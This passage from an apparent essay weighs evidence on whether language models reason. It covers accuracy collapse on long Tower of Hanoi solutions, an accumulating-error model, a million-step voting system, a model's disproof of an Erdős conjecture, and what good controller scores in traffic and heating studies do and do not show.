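Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for the collapse. They gave three models a simple rule for each Tower of Hanoi move, so the models didn't need to work out a strategy. They also numbered the disks in random order to keep them from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

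They attribute this to small errors in how a model picks out the relevant parts of a long text. These errors add up until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the rate of small errors, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, the probability of getting *c* moves right is

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with a constant chance of error at each move, for an imagined model that solves five disks 97% of the time.

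| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with a constant error rate | Accuracy with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 78% | 5% |

Accumulating errors can produce the sudden failure that the Apple team observed, but a constant error rate can't. The formula fitted results from eight kinds of task well, except that it failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model follow a fixed method. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed cause is right, but it shows that a collapse can happen without any loss of understanding. Whether the collapse counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out a long procedure without mistakes.

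Mistakes in carrying out a long strategy can be prevented. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, for each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Because the prompt included the strategy, the result shows only that the system could carry it out.

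The sizes at which models failed in 2025 do not apply to all later models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reported similar collapses in nine kinds of puzzle, but its models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple team had already tested. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, GPT-5's longest valid plan had several times as many steps as the eight-disk solution, though for a different kind of problem.

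Most of the controllers in the traffic, heating and insulin studies work more like Meyerson and colleagues' system than like the models in Apple's test. They receive new readings before each decision, so a mistake in one decision needn't ruin the later ones. A model may therefore control a building's heating well and still be unable to keep track of a long plan, such as the solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

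### Proofs of open problems

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. No one had solved the problem before, so the model can't have copied the solution from its training data. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the claim that language models can only repeat known solutions.

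Kambhampati accepts that approximate retrieval can combine old material in new ways, and the mathematicians did the kind of outside checking he recommends. But every step of a proof has to fit with the others, so the result is hard to reconcile with his view that models can supply the pieces but cannot assemble them. Chollet and colleagues can accommodate it more easily, because they had already noted that AI systems were producing new scientific knowledge in fields that, like mathematics, have a large literature and checkable results.

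The proof doesn't show how any particular controller chose its actions. GPT-4, which controlled the simulated office's heating in 2023, was a much earlier model than the one that disproved the conjecture. Even that later model might control an office's heating simply by turning it up in cold rooms. ThermoLLM controlled its building well with its language model's reasoning effort set to "none".

### What a model can do and what it did

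Showing that a model can reason about traffic takes different evidence from showing that it did so when it chose a particular green light. A clear success on a problem that recall and luck can't solve shows that the model can reason about traffic, at least under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show that the model reasoned on another occasion, when an easier method would have worked.

A failure is also limited evidence about a model's capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 accurately measured its performance when the software discarded its reasoning, but was a poor guide to what the model could do.

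Bayes' rule shows why good control scores in ordinary conditions may not be evidence of reasoning. Suppose a controller either follows a familiar rule or forecasts the effects of its actions, and either method would make the right choice 95% of the time in ordinary conditions. Each right choice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even a thousand of them leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. If forecasting would make the right choice 90% of the time in an unusual situation and the rule only 10%, one right choice there multiplies the odds in favour of forecasting by nine.

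Researchers can create such situations by changing the task so that the familiar rule fails. They can also intervene in the process that leads to an action, as Mouseli and Moayedi did when they swapped reasoning traces. Neither the office studies nor the wheat study included such an intervention. They show that language models can produce good actions in those settings, but without an intervention we can't tell whether the models' explanations describe how the models chose those actions.
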